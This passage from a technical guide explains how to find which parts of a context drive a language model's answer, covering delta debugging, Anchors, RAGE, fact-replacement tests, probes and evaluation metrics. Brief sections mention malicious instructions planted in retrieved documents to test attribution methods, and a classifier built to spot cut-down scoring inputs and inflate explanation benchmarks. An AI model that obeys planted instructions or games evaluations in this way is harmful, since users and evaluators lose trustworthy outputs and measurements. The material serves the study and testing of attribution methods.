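| Delta debugging | at most 13 if one part is enough, up to 10,300 otherwise | a set that cannot lose any single part |
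| All subsets, smallest first | up to 5,050 for a set of two | a smallest set |

A variant of delta debugging finds one decisive part instead of a whole set. It keeps two contexts, one that produces the answer and a smaller one that doesn't, and reduces the difference between them to one part. On the compiler crash, this took 59 runs. In the footbridge example, it might report that adding B to A changes the answer from "cannot tell" to "2014". B is decisive here only because A is present and C is absent.

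Zeller and Hildebrandt also warn that a shortened input can cause a different failure. They started with 1,000 random characters that crashed a text formatter. They could cut these to two characters when any crash counted, but only to 60 when the program had to crash at the same point. The same problem arises when a language model answers "no". The model may answer "no" because a sentence rules something out, and still answer "no" without that sentence because it now has no evidence for "yes". The tester can make the test stricter by asking for a reason and counting only answers that give the same one, but this usually leaves a larger set of parts.

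### Sufficient Input Subsets and Anchors

Carter and colleagues called their sets *sufficient input subsets*. Their search repeatedly deletes the least important feature until none are left, then puts features back, starting with the last one deleted, until the score reaches the threshold. The features put back form one set. The search then repeats on the other features until they can no longer reach the threshold. Finding *k* sets among *n* features takes at most on the order of *kn*² model runs.

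On the footbridge, this would find both {C} and {A, B}. But the sets never overlap, so the search can miss alternatives that share a part. Suppose the context contains A and two copies of B. The search finds A with one copy of B, leaving the other copy, which is not sufficient alone. Carter and colleagues say that everything responsible for the decision must lie within the sets they find. In this example the second copy of B is outside those sets, although it would have worked just as well as the first.

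They also compared two networks of similar accuracy and found that sets sufficient for one were typically insufficient for the other. Sentences that people had marked as describing a beer's aroma also often did not preserve the network's rating.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published the Anchors method in 2018. An anchor has to preserve the model's answer for most of the ways in which the rest of the input could vary, whereas a sufficient input subset has to preserve it when everything else is missing. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an earlier version of the idea, scores an anchor by its precision, which Watson and colleagues also use to measure sufficiency. *MAnchors* (2025) describes the full method as seeking a rule that very probably reaches a chosen precision and, among such rules, has the greatest coverage (applies to the most inputs).

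Over all selections of footbridge sentences, {C} and {A, B} are equally precise, but {C} has greater coverage because half of the selections contain C and only a quarter contain both A and B. With a precision threshold of 0.7, {A} also qualifies as an anchor. Its precision is 0.75 because three-quarters of the selections containing A also contain B or C. The model can't answer from A alone, so an anchor with a low threshold may not be a sufficient set.

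Anchors builds its rules by forward addition, but extends several of the best candidates at each step instead of one (*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, 2021). This makes it less likely to get stuck after a poor first choice. It can still return a rule that is longer than necessary (*Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, 2021).

### When extra text destroys the answer

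Language models are often not monotone. Suppose someone asks how many chairs are in a hall, and the context is:

- "The hall had 40 chairs on Sunday."
- "The caretaker carried in five more on Monday."
- "The caretaker took five away on Tuesday."

Given all three sentences, the model answers 40. Without the Monday sentence it answers 35, without the Tuesday sentence it answers 45, and without the Sunday sentence it can't answer. Because removing any one sentence changes the result, backward elimination keeps all three, whatever order it tests them in. But this set isn't minimal, because the tester can remove the Monday and Tuesday sentences together and the model still answers 40 from the Sunday sentence alone.

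A search that stops at the first failure never gets that far. Carter and colleagues keep deleting because a score can drop below the threshold and recover later. Delta debugging would find the Sunday sentence because it also runs single parts alone. But it would miss the sentence if it used a shortcut that Zeller and Hildebrandt suggest to reduce the number of runs, which is to assume that if a set has lost the answer, all its subsets lose it too. Once the Sunday and Monday sentences together had produced 45, the tester would never try the Sunday sentence alone.

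A single pass can also keep a part that is no longer needed. In the earlier example, C gives the correct year, E is a newspaper's wrong date, and F says that the newspaper withdrew its report. If the tester removes F first, the answer changes to the wrong date, so the tester puts F back. The tester can then remove E without changing the answer, but has to keep C. The result is {C, F}, although F was needed only while E was present. Testing the remaining parts again would remove F.

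More seriously, a search can return evidence that the full context had cancelled. Zeller and Hildebrandt describe a program that fails on web pages with an unclosed tag. If a page closes its first tag but not its second, delta debugging may remove the first closing tag and report the first tag as the cause. Similarly, if a newspaper reports a date and then withdraws it, and an engineer's log later gives the same date, a search may return the newspaper report alone. That report is enough to produce the answer, but the model may not have used it in the full context.

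### How RAGE searches documents and their order

In *RAGE Against the Machine* (2024), Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues present a tool that searches combinations of the documents retrieved for a question. It can remove documents until the original answer changes, or add them to an empty context until a chosen answer appears. Either way, it tries single documents first, then pairs, then groups of three. Among groups of the same size, it starts with those with the highest total relevance, measured by either the model's attention or the search engine's scores. Only the search engine's scores are available for a black-box model.

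The tool stops at the first success or when it reaches a limit on the number of runs. If it succeeds, no smaller set would have worked, even if the model is not monotone. Finding a set of three among ten documents takes at most 175 runs, not counting the runs with the full and empty contexts. With 100 documents, it could take 166,750. The order of testing can save runs if the relevance scores are good, but the researchers do not report how many runs it saves.

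RAGE also changes the order of the documents without removing any. It starts with the orders in which the fewest pairs of documents have swapped places. In one demonstration, Llama 2 had to choose the best of three tennis players and picked Roger Federer. The first document ranked players by matches won, with Federer at the top. Moving that document to second place changed the answer to Novak Djokovic. In another case, the model named the wrong US Open champion whenever the most recent document moved from the end towards the middle. Deleting documents also changes the positions of the others, so the tester should try a retained set in more than one order.

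For each answer, RAGE reports any document that was present every time the model gave that answer. In the Federer case, this was the document about matches won. Such a rule means that the model never gave the answer without the document, but the model may still give a different answer when the document is present. For the footbridge, no sentence is present every time the model answers "2014", so RAGE would report no rule.

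### Rules that hold whatever else is present

Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems*, look for stricter rules. Under a retention rule, the output meets a condition chosen by the tester whenever certain documents are present, whichever other documents are there. Under an omission rule, the output meets the condition whenever certain documents are absent, again whichever others are there. In the footbridge example, the minimal retention rules for "2014" correspond to the minimal sufficient sets, and the minimal omission rules for "cannot tell" correspond to the minimal counterfactual sets.

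The search for retention rules starts with all the documents and works down to smaller sets. If a set fails, the search can skip all its subsets, because a rule has to hold for every larger set that contains it. This saves four of the 16 runs in the footbridge example. The search works even if the model isn't monotone, because this requirement is part of the definition of a rule. In the example of the chairs, the only retention rule for "40" contains all three sentences. The Sunday sentence is sufficient alone, but it is not a rule because adding the Monday sentence changes the answer.

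Rorseth and colleagues measured how many combinations their searches skipped with GPT-5 mini on 50 HotpotQA questions, using one to ten documents. The search for retention rules skipped up to about half of the combinations, and the search for omission rules up to about 70%. With ten documents, the retention search needed around 500 runs and the omission search around 250, compared with 1,024 for all combinations. In a simulation where the model always needed exactly two documents, the share skipped approached 75% for retention rules and 25% for omission rules. The real model reversed this pattern because it often answered correctly without having both documents, so more retention rules held and the search for them had fewer combinations to skip.

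In the worst case, the search still has to run every combination, so the researchers consider ten documents a practical limit. For longer lists, they propose searching groups of documents and then dividing only the groups that appear in a minimal rule. In an illustrative case with 50 documents containing malicious instructions, this takes at most 78 runs to find a pair that works only together. This approach relies on only a few documents being needed.

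If the model's answers vary between runs, a true rule that allows no exceptions can still fail testing. A rule about two of ten documents has to hold for all 256 combinations of the other eight. If the model goes wrong by chance in 1% of runs, a true rule has an 8% chance of passing every test. Running each combination three times and taking the majority answer raises this to 93%.

Rorseth and colleagues found that, with GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, taking a majority over up to ten runs made almost no difference to how well the rules matched the documents that HotpotQA marks as necessary. But they used only five documents, so a rule about two of them had to hold for just eight combinations of the other three. The rules for individual questions could also have changed without affecting the overall match.

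For all three models, the search found nearly every expected retention rule but also many unexpected ones. Some came from models guessing, and others from documents the benchmark had labeled irrelevant. For example, one question asked whether the Beastie Boys or The Shins formed first, and a document with the release date of an early Beastie Boys song could replace the one about the band. Here the unexpected rule describes the model correctly, and the benchmark's labels are incomplete.

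### Checking the retained set

Whichever search the tester uses, the result needs checking with new runs:

1. Decide how often the model has to give the original answer for a set to pass.
2. Run the retained set alone, in its original order and in at least one other.
3. Remove each member once more. If the set still passes, leave that part out and repeat this step.
4. If the set has five members or fewer, run all its subsets. This catches cases like the chairs, where two parts have to go together.
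5. Search the full context again in several different orders.

Random orders are an inefficient way to find alternatives. For the footbridge, two-thirds of orders lead to {C} and one-third to {A, B}, so five random orders have a 14% chance of finding only one of the two. A better method is to begin each new search by removing a member of a set already found. Removing C first leads to {A, B}, and removing A or B first leads to {C}.

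For a model whose answers vary, the threshold might be the original answer in at least nine of ten runs. If the model gives the original answer 95% of the time without an unnecessary part, the search has a 9% chance of keeping that part by mistake. If removing a necessary part lowers the rate to 50%, the search has a 1% chance of discarding it. This balance is sensible because step 3 can remove an unnecessary part later, but the search does not restore a necessary part once it has discarded it.

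The threshold should stay the same throughout the search. If the tester compares each result only with the one before, the rate at which the model gives its original answer could fall from 95% to 90% and then to 85% without any single drop looking important. After ten such drops, the rate would be 45%.

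## When the model already knows the answer

In the earlier example of the moon's diameter, suppose the model answers "3,475 kilometres" with a probability of 0.97 when the encyclopaedia entry is in its context. If it learned the figure in training, deleting the entry might lower the probability only to 0.94, a leave-one-out score of 0.03. For a model that had never learned the figure, the probability might fall to 0.02, a score of 3.88, even though the entry supports the answer equally well in both cases.

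The low score accurately reflects the text's effect but doesn't measure its value as evidence. Parametric knowledge, what a model learned in training and can use without the context, acts like another copy of the fact. The tester can't delete that copy, so removing all the copies together isn't an option here.

Trinh and colleagues give the example of a documentation passage stating that the function df.append() works in version 1 of the pandas library. The model may already have learned this, so a system that keeps only high-scoring passages could discard the passage, even though a programmer needs it to check the answer.

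### Starting with a run without context

Before scoring any passages, the tester should ask the question several times without any of the context. If the model still gives the original answer, low scores don't show that the passages are irrelevant. If it can't answer, low scores are less likely to be due to parametric knowledge and more likely to be due to repeated evidence in the context.

A model told to answer only from the documents may refuse when there are none, even if it knows the answer, so the tester should also try an instruction that allows it to use what it knows. The wording of the question matters too. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) used three prompt formats and counted a fact as known if the model produced it with any of them. Guessing can make a model look better informed than it is, particularly on yes-or-no questions.

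A model that can answer correctly without the documents may still be influenced by them when they are present. *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that context often stops models from using facts they have learned. Telling the models to rely on their own knowledge helped, but they still used less of it than they could without the context.

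Irrelevant text can change how often a model answers from a false statement in its context. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London", then asked for the capital. Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, answered from the false statement 29% of the time. With about 128 tokens of text on plant cells between the statement and the question, this rose to 93%. The same filler lowered the figure in some other models, by up to 28 percentage points for Qwen3 models and 39 for Ministral-3 models.

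Deleting a passage with no relevant evidence can change an answer by changing whether the model uses its memory. A run with an unrelated passage of similar length is a useful second baseline because it shows whether the model can still recall the answer with other text in the prompt.

### Teaching a model the facts before the test

Testers rarely know what a commercial model has learned, so Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned open models on a chosen set of texts. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They could then score the same passages before and after the model learned the facts.

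Their benchmark, WMDP-Cyber++, has 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Each comes with three passages from the training texts and three from texts the researchers kept out of training. GPT-4o selected the passages for relevance and rewrote them as one continuous document, with markers showing where each passage began. Training raised accuracy without any context from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3 8B. The third model was Qwen3 32B.

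The researchers tested four attribution methods, including ContextCite and AttriBoT. TokenShapley compares the model's internal representation of each word in the response with those of the words in the context, and computes Shapley-type scores from the closest matches. TracLLM repeatedly splits the context in half and keeps the highest-scoring groups. A group's score depends on what the group adds to an empty context and what its removal takes from the full context.

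To check whether a method has found the right passages, Trinh and colleagues measure accuracy under four conditions. The accuracies here are invented:

| Condition | Passages in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No context | none | 40% |
| Full context | all six | 80% |
| Top parts removed | all except the highest-scoring ones | 60% |
| Top parts only | only the highest-scoring ones | 70% |

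With *A* for accuracy, the measures of sufficiency and necessity mentioned earlier are

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{A_{\text{top only}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{none}}} \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{top removed}}}{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{none}}}$$

In this example, the context adds 40 percentage points. The top passages alone recover 30 of those points, a sufficiency of 0.75, and removing these passages loses 20 points, a necessity of 0.50. Trinh and colleagues combine the two scores by taking the square root of their product, which is about 0.61.

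These ratios become unstable when the context adds little. If accuracy is 78% without context and 80% with it, the denominator is two percentage points. Sufficiency is then 0.5 if the top passages give 79% and 1 if they give 80%, although that one-point difference may be due to chance. If the context lowers accuracy, the denominator is negative and the ratios are meaningless.

Trinh and colleagues reduce this problem by computing the ratios on the models before the extra training, but they don't report how much accuracy the context added. It may have added very little for Llama 3 8B, where all 18 ratios for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM are multiples of one eighth, after rounding. This pattern would appear if the context added only eight correct answers, and one more correct answer would then change a ratio by 0.125. It would also appear if the context added eight percentage points and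 accuracies were rounded to whole points. Small differences between the methods on this model are therefore weak evidence.

### What changed after training

The researchers used rank-biased overlap to compare each method's rankings of the passages before and after training. This measure is 1 for identical rankings and, at the setting they used, depends mostly on the first few places. Agreement ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Two random orderings of six passages would average about 0.32, so the lowest results are barely better than chance.

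Scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM also fell after training, as expected of methods that measure changes in the response's probability. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly, but its rankings before and after training agreed no better than 0.46, so rankings can change for reasons other than falling scores. For example, small random differences can reorder passages with nearly equal scores. A comparison with models trained on unrelated text would show how much of the change comes from learning these facts.

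Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the scores could separate passages the model had been trained on from passages new to it. They adapted each method to label high-scoring passages as new and low-scoring ones as already known. No method got more than 52% of the labels right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

That result is weaker evidence against removal scores than it seems, because the test used only questions that the model could answer without any context after training. For such a question, the model may not need a new passage any more than a familiar one, so an accurate removal score could be low for both. Removal scores measure whether the answer depends on a passage, but the labels record only where the passage came from.

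The ranking of the methods also depended on the measure. On TyDi QA with Llama 3 8B, removing the part ContextCite ranked highest reduced the response's log-probability much more (64.2) than removing the part TracLLM ranked highest (17.3). On the cybersecurity questions, TracLLM had the best combined score for sufficiency and necessity in seven of nine comparisons. Trinh and colleagues conclude that accuracy-based measures detect something that probability-based measures miss. This is plausible, but they used different datasets for the two kinds of measure, which may account for part of the disagreement.

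### Whether a score should stay the same

Trinh and colleagues treat low agreement between the rankings as a fault in the methods. They assume that a passage that contributes to an answer still contributes after the model has learned the same fact, so a faithful method should give it the same rank.

That requirement is reasonable for a measure of support but not for a measure of causal effect. Suppose that before training, removing a passage lowers the probability of an answer from 0.90 to 0.30, a score of 1.10. After training, removing it lowers the probability only to 0.88, a score of 0.02. A score that stayed at 1.10 would imply a threefold fall that no longer happens. Trinh and colleagues themselves describe an attribution score as "a property of the context-model pair", which implies that it can change when the model does.

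A better argument for their position is that the trained model might still take its answer from the passage, even though it could have recalled the fact, much as Suzy's rock broke the bottle that Billy's would have broken anyway. On Halpern and Pearl's approach, the passage can count as a cause if the answer would have depended on it had the model not learned the fact. The model before training provides a version of that situation. Its score and the trained model's score can both be correct, because the first measures how much the passage matters to a model that doesn't know the fact, and the second how much it matters to one that does.

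The assumption affects which method looks best. Trinh and colleagues combine ranking agreement with their score for sufficiency and necessity. On Qwen3 8B with the top three passages, TracLLM was better at finding passages that affected accuracy (0.65 against 0.53), but TokenShapley scored higher on the combined measure (0.47 against 0.45) because its rankings changed less. Anyone who thinks the rankings should change has no reason to prefer TokenShapley in this comparison.

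Users of a closed model don't have access to a version from before it learned a fact, but they can report the removal score and separately check whether the passage entails the answer.

### Replacing a fact with a false one

Replacing a fact with a false but plausible one tests whether the model follows a passage that contradicts its memory, which deletion can't show. If the tester changes the moon's diameter in the entry to 3,210 kilometres and the model outputs that figure, the answer came from the entry. If the model still outputs 3,475, the figure came either from its memory or from elsewhere in the context, so the tester has to replace every copy of the true figure.

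Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues automated this test in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021). They took questions that a model had answered correctly from a passage and replaced the answer throughout the passage with another of the same type, such as a name, date, number or place. In one edited passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked whom the country fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

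They counted how often a model gave the original answer (*pₒ*) and the substitute (*pₛ*), and defined the memorization ratio as

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

If a model gives the original answer to 20 of 100 questions, the substitute to 45 and something else to 35, the ratio is 20/65, or 0.31. This ratio leaves out the 35 other answers, so the tester should report those too. Such answers were common in the experiments. A T5 model trained on one set of questions rarely gave the substitute more than half the time, and it gave the original answer at most 20% of the time. A model trained on questions about news articles gave the original answer up to 75% of the time.

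Some of these errors may have come from awkward text. Human graders found 84% of the altered passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals. As a control, Longpre and colleagues replaced the answer with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". This doesn't contradict anything the model has learned, so a wrong answer means the edit itself disrupted the model.

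Later researchers got very different results by changing the evidence. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) replaced the answer in every retrieved passage. When given many passages, one system had a memorization ratio below 3.6% on Natural Questions. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) used ChatGPT to write a coherent false passage from scratch, for example one in which Jeff Dean rather than Demis Hassabis was DeepMind's chief scientist. This avoids passages in which one altered name conflicts with the surrounding text.

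### How current models respond

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested five models on 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film. The table shows how often each model repeated a false sentence from the prompt. The last column comes from a test with 100 of these questions.

| Model | False sentence before the question | After the model had given its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
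|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

When told to use only the document, all five models repeated the false fact every time. The same model can therefore follow the context almost always or almost never, depending on the instructions, so the tester has to leave the user's instructions unchanged.

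These figures include questions that the models couldn't answer correctly without context. GPT-5.5 got 62% right without it and DeepSeek V3 got 40%. A model that repeats a false sentence about an unfamiliar film may have no correct answer to override. But missing knowledge doesn't explain the high figures for GPT-5.5. On the questions it had answered correctly without context, it repeated the false sentence 98.2% of the time, even when the prompt included its earlier answer.

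The wording of the question can matter as much as the instructions. Fouilhé and colleagues found that replacing an ordinary question with a sentence to complete, beginning "Of course, the capital of...", made a difference of 95 percentage points in how often Qwen3-14B gave the memorized capital. They also ran the models without the false statements. Some small models that never gave a book's real author when the prompt included a false statement couldn't name any of the authors without it either. Without that check, these models would have seemed very faithful to the context.

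### What replacement leaves unknown

A false fact also makes a passage less familiar. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *MemoReason* by replacing the people, places, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia extracts with invented ones. They preserved each text's structure and kept the new details consistent, so that totals still added up and events stayed in order.

When details were replaced, the accuracy of all nine models fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points (7.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6) on questions that required reasoning and whose answers changed with the details. Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers repeated the real fact, so a wrong answer after a replacement is poor evidence that the model answered from memory, unless it matches the original answer. Replacing about half the details reduced accuracy more than replacing all of them, perhaps because familiar names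 then appeared alongside claims that contradicted what the models had learned. Changing one fact in a well-known story creates the same kind of mixture.

Together, the run without context and the run with a false fact allow these conclusions:

| Answer without context | Answer with the false fact | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| wrong or none | false fact | The model needs the context and follows this passage. |
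| original | false fact | The model can answer from memory, but the passage overrides it. |
| original | original | Memory or another copy is enough, and the passage does not override it. |
| wrong or none | original | The context probably contains other evidence for the answer. |
| either | something else | The edit may have disrupted the model, so the result is unclear. |

The second row is the easiest to overinterpret. A model asked about the moon could read the figure from the entry whenever there is one and recall it otherwise. Or it could recall the figure first, compare it with the entry, and change its answer only if they disagree. Both methods would produce 3,475 with the original entry, 3,475 without it and 3,210 with the altered one. The tester can say that the model follows the entry when the entry contradicts its memory, but not that the model took the original answer from the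 entry.

### Reading the source from inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to detect the source of an answer without creating a conflict. They train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's hidden states as input. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token.

Training the probe requires answers whose source is known. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) used prompts that contradicted facts the models had learned, and labelled each answer by whether it matched the prompt or the memorized fact. This method has the same weakness as fact replacement, because the probe learns only from prompts where the two sources disagree.

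Brink and colleagues avoided conflicts. They took passages from Wikipedia and tested whether three open models of seven or eight billion parameters could name a person, place or other entity without the passage. If a model could, they removed the name from the passage so that the model had to recall it. Otherwise, they left the name in so that the model had to read it.

The best probes scored 0.96 out of 1, averaged over the two sources. A classifier that saw only the words of the passages scored about 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording revealed only part of the answer. On prompts with conflicts, the new probe scored 0.77 to 0.81 and the earlier one 0.64 to 0.76.

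When the models could answer a question either from memory or from the passage, the probe classified 87.1% of their answers as coming from the context. If that is correct, models often take an answer from the passage that they could have recalled, and leave-one-out would give low scores to passages that the models had used.

But there is no independent way to check the 87.1%, because both sources give the same answer. In the training examples, the answer appeared in the passage only when the model had to read it, so the probe may partly detect whether the answer is in the prompt. Brink and colleagues tested for this by placing the right answer in an unrelated passage. The probe's score fell to 0.724, and a more complex version's score fell to 0.541, close to chance. The simpler probe therefore detects more than the presence of the answer, but its results on the ambiguous cases are still uncertain.

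A probe also labels the whole context as the source rather than a particular passage, and each model needs its own probe. Testers can't train a probe for a closed model, so they have to rely on the model's answers without the context and with facts in the context altered.

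## Checking whether an explanation is right

Two methods can rank the same sentences differently, and the rankings alone don't show which one to believe. Suppose someone asks a model which platform the 9:15 train to Leeds leaves from, and the context contains four sentences:

- Timetable: "The 9:15 to Leeds leaves from platform 4."
- Notice: "Passengers for the 9:15 to Leeds should go to platform 4."
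- Closures: "Platforms 1 to 3 are closed today."
- Café: "The café is next to the ticket office."

The model answers "platform 4". The café sentence has no effect, and the probability of the answer depends on the other three:

| Kept, with or without the café | Probability of "platform 4" |
|---|---|
| timetable, notice, closures | 0.90 |
| timetable, closures | 0.88 |
| notice, closures | 0.85 |
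| timetable, notice | 0.80 |
| timetable | 0.78 |
| notice | 0.75 |
| closures | 0.30 |
| none | 0.10 |

The timetable and the notice contain the same fact, so leave-one-out gives them scores of only 0.06 and 0.02 and ranks the closures first with 0.12. A linear surrogate fitted to the log-odds for every subset ranks the timetable first (1.76), then the notice (1.55) and the closures (0.88).

### Scoring an explanation

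Cohen-Wang and colleagues compare methods by their top-*k* log-probability drop. The tester removes the *k* highest-scoring parts, which form the set *Sₖ*, and measures how far the log-probability of the original response falls:

$$\text{drop}_k = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus S_k, Q)$$

A larger drop means that the method found parts with a greater joint effect.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets for text classifiers, uses plain probabilities. Comprehensiveness is how much the probability of the model's answer falls when the tester removes the selected text, and sufficiency is how much it falls when the tester keeps only that text. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness but *low* sufficiency, because the selected text alone should preserve the answer. For the ratio that Trinh and colleagues call sufficiency, higher is better.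 For methods that score every token, *ERASER* averages the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

For the train, the measures give these results:

| Measure | Leave-one-out | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 drop | ln(0.90/0.80) = 0.12 | ln(0.90/0.85) = 0.06 |
| Top-2 drop | ln(0.90/0.75) = 0.18 | ln(0.90/0.30) = 1.10 |
| Comprehensiveness, top two | 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 |
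| Sufficiency, top two | 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 |

Leave-one-out does better on the top-1 drop and sufficiency, while the surrogate does better on the other two measures. The surrogate's top two sentences state the same fact. Removing both is very damaging, but keeping both is slightly worse than keeping one of them along with the closures.

The linear datamodeling score, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues also use, tests all the scores instead of only the highest. The tester keeps random selections of parts, adds up the scores in each selection, and checks whether selections with higher totals make the response more probable.

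| Kept | Actual probability | Total of leave-one-out scores | Total of surrogate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| notice, closures | 0.85 | 0.14 | 2.43 |
| timetable, notice | 0.80 | 0.08 | 3.31 |
| timetable, café | 0.78 | 0.06 | 1.76 |
| closures, café | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| café | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The score is the Spearman correlation between the two orders. For *n* selections without ties, where *d* is the difference between a selection's two ranks, it is

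$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Leave-one-out places the closures and the café second when they should be fourth, which moves two other selections down one place each. The squared differences add up to 6, so the score is 0.70. The surrogate only swaps the top two selections and scores 0.90.

### Why leave-one-out wins its own test

The top-1 drop repeats the most damaging deletion from leave-one-out. The 0.12 in the table is the leave-one-out score of the closures, so no other method could have scored higher. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore call leave-one-out an "oracle" for this measure.

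Scoring best on the top-1 drop therefore doesn't show that a leave-one-out explanation is right. If a deletion leaves a later "she" with nobody to refer to, the damage affects both the explanation and the test. In the train example, leave-one-out scores best by choosing the closures, although the model still gives the right platform with a probability of 0.80 without them.

The top-*k* drop is still useful for judging methods that need less compute. If AttriBoT's shortcuts achieve nearly the same top-1 drop as full leave-one-out, they have found a sentence that matters almost as much as the one leave-one-out found. For larger *k*, other methods can score higher than leave-one-out, but a method that searches all sets of *k* parts for the largest drop would again score highest by definition.

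If an explanation came from deleting text, replacing the text instead can make the test more independent. The test also needs new runs if the model's answers vary from run to run.

Someone who controls the model can also inflate these scores. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes adding a component to a classifier to detect whether an input is a normal text or one of the cut-down texts used for scoring. On a dataset of medical trials, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.13 to 0.61, and that of random explanations from 0.05 to 0.65. The classifier's F1, a measure of prediction quality, stayed at 58.2. A high score can therefore come from how a model treats cut-down texts, even when the explanation is random.

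### Evidence marked by people

Another way to check an explanation is to compare it with evidence that people have marked. DeYoung and colleagues did this with film reviews, using a measure that is 1 when a method ranks every marked word above every unmarked one. The classifier's attention weights scored 0.417, LIME 0.280 and a random ranking 0.259. But removing the words LIME ranked highest reduced the classifier's confidence in its prediction more than removing those attention ranked highest, with comprehensiveness scores of 0.187 and 0.129.

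Agreement with the evidence people marked can show that an explanation is plausible, or that the selected text supports the answer, but DeYoung and colleagues point out that it can't show that the model used the text. Annotators also often stop once they have marked enough to justify the answer, so a method can lose points for correctly finding a second copy of a fact. DeYoung and colleagues reduced this problem by collecting exhaustive annotations for some of their test data.

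### Planted evidence

The tester can also add text with a known effect and check whether the explanation identifies that text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in the context, some written by hand and others produced by optimisation. When they applied ContextCite to the responses, it ranked the planted instruction first more than 95% of the time.

Planting evidence in the context can show that a method finds one kind of cause. The tester has to run the model with and without the planted text to confirm that it affects the answer, since a model may ignore a planted instruction. An instruction to ignore everything else is also much easier to find than ordinary evidence, because it usually sits in one place and has a large effect. For a harder test, the tester can plant the same made-up fact twice or split it between two sentences. Leave-one-out should miss the repeated fact,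 while a method designed to handle repetition should find both copies.

### Removals that the method has not seen

An explanation based on removal predicts what the model will do when parts of its context are missing. The most direct check is to make new removals and compare the results with the predictions, using either the linear datamodeling score or the average error. Cohen-Wang and colleagues set some removals aside for this check and found that LASSO predicted their effects well after only a few runs.

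The surrogate's 0.90 for the train isn't an independent check, because the surrogate was fitted on all five selections. The 0.70 for leave-one-out is more independent, because those runs each removed a single sentence and these selections remove at least two.

Testing scores on new removals can show only that they predict the model's behaviour under that kind of removal. For example, scores that predict random removals well can still be wrong about single removals. The linear datamodeling score also compares only the predicted and actual order of the selections, so a method can score 1 even if all its predicted effects are ten times too large.

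### A controlled test of highlighted words

Planted facts can also test whether an explanation shows where an answer came from. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2026) uses passages that contradict what the models had learned. One passage places the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. A model that answers "Ankara" must have used the passage, while one that answers "Newport" presumably relied on memory.

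They built four types of prompt:

- one passage that contradicts the model's memory;
- one irrelevant passage with a tempting wrong answer, such as a wrestling company based in Santiago;
- two passages that contradict the model's memory and each other;
- one irrelevant passage and one that contradicts the model's memory.

Sun and colleagues compared four methods of highlighting important tokens, using four datasets and five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Feature ablation is leave-one-out for single tokens, replacing each in turn with a padding token. Integrated gradients estimates a token's effect by gradually changing the whole input from padding to the real text. The attention method uses the weights of one attention head, a component that determines how much the model draws on each earlier token. MechLight, their own method, also uses one head, but specifically the one that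 most favours the model's answer over a rival answer.

If an explanation is right, an observer who sees only the scores of the five top-ranked tokens should be able to tell whether the model used its memory or the passage. With one contradictory passage, feature ablation typically removed 19.8% of the observer's uncertainty about this, MechLight 16.5%, and the other two methods about 9%. With two contradictory passages, the observer had to tell which one the model had used. Feature ablation removed 17.9% of that uncertainty and MechLight 24.9%, so even the best method left about three-quarters of it.

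Sun and colleagues also checked whether the methods ranked the answer highly among the tokens. A method scores 1 if it ranks the answer first, 1/2 if second and 1/10 if tenth. With one contradictory passage, the median score was 0.345 for MechLight, 0.310 for integrated gradients and 0.175 for feature ablation. The attention method averaged 0.147. In a sample of failures, the highlighted tokens were often punctuation, words next to the answer, or question words such as "who".

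All four methods did worse on longer passages. With two long passages, feature ablation and integrated gradients favoured the later one, while MechLight and the attention method favoured the earlier one. Swapping the passages didn't change this pattern, so it depended on position rather than content.

These results also mean that a good score on removal-based measures such as comprehensiveness is not enough to show that an explanation identifies the source. Integrated gradients and the attention method scored well on measures of this kind but revealed little about whether the model had used its context. Sun and colleagues call this surprising, but elsewhere they see a possible link between the two kinds of test because feature ablation and MechLight did better than the other methods.

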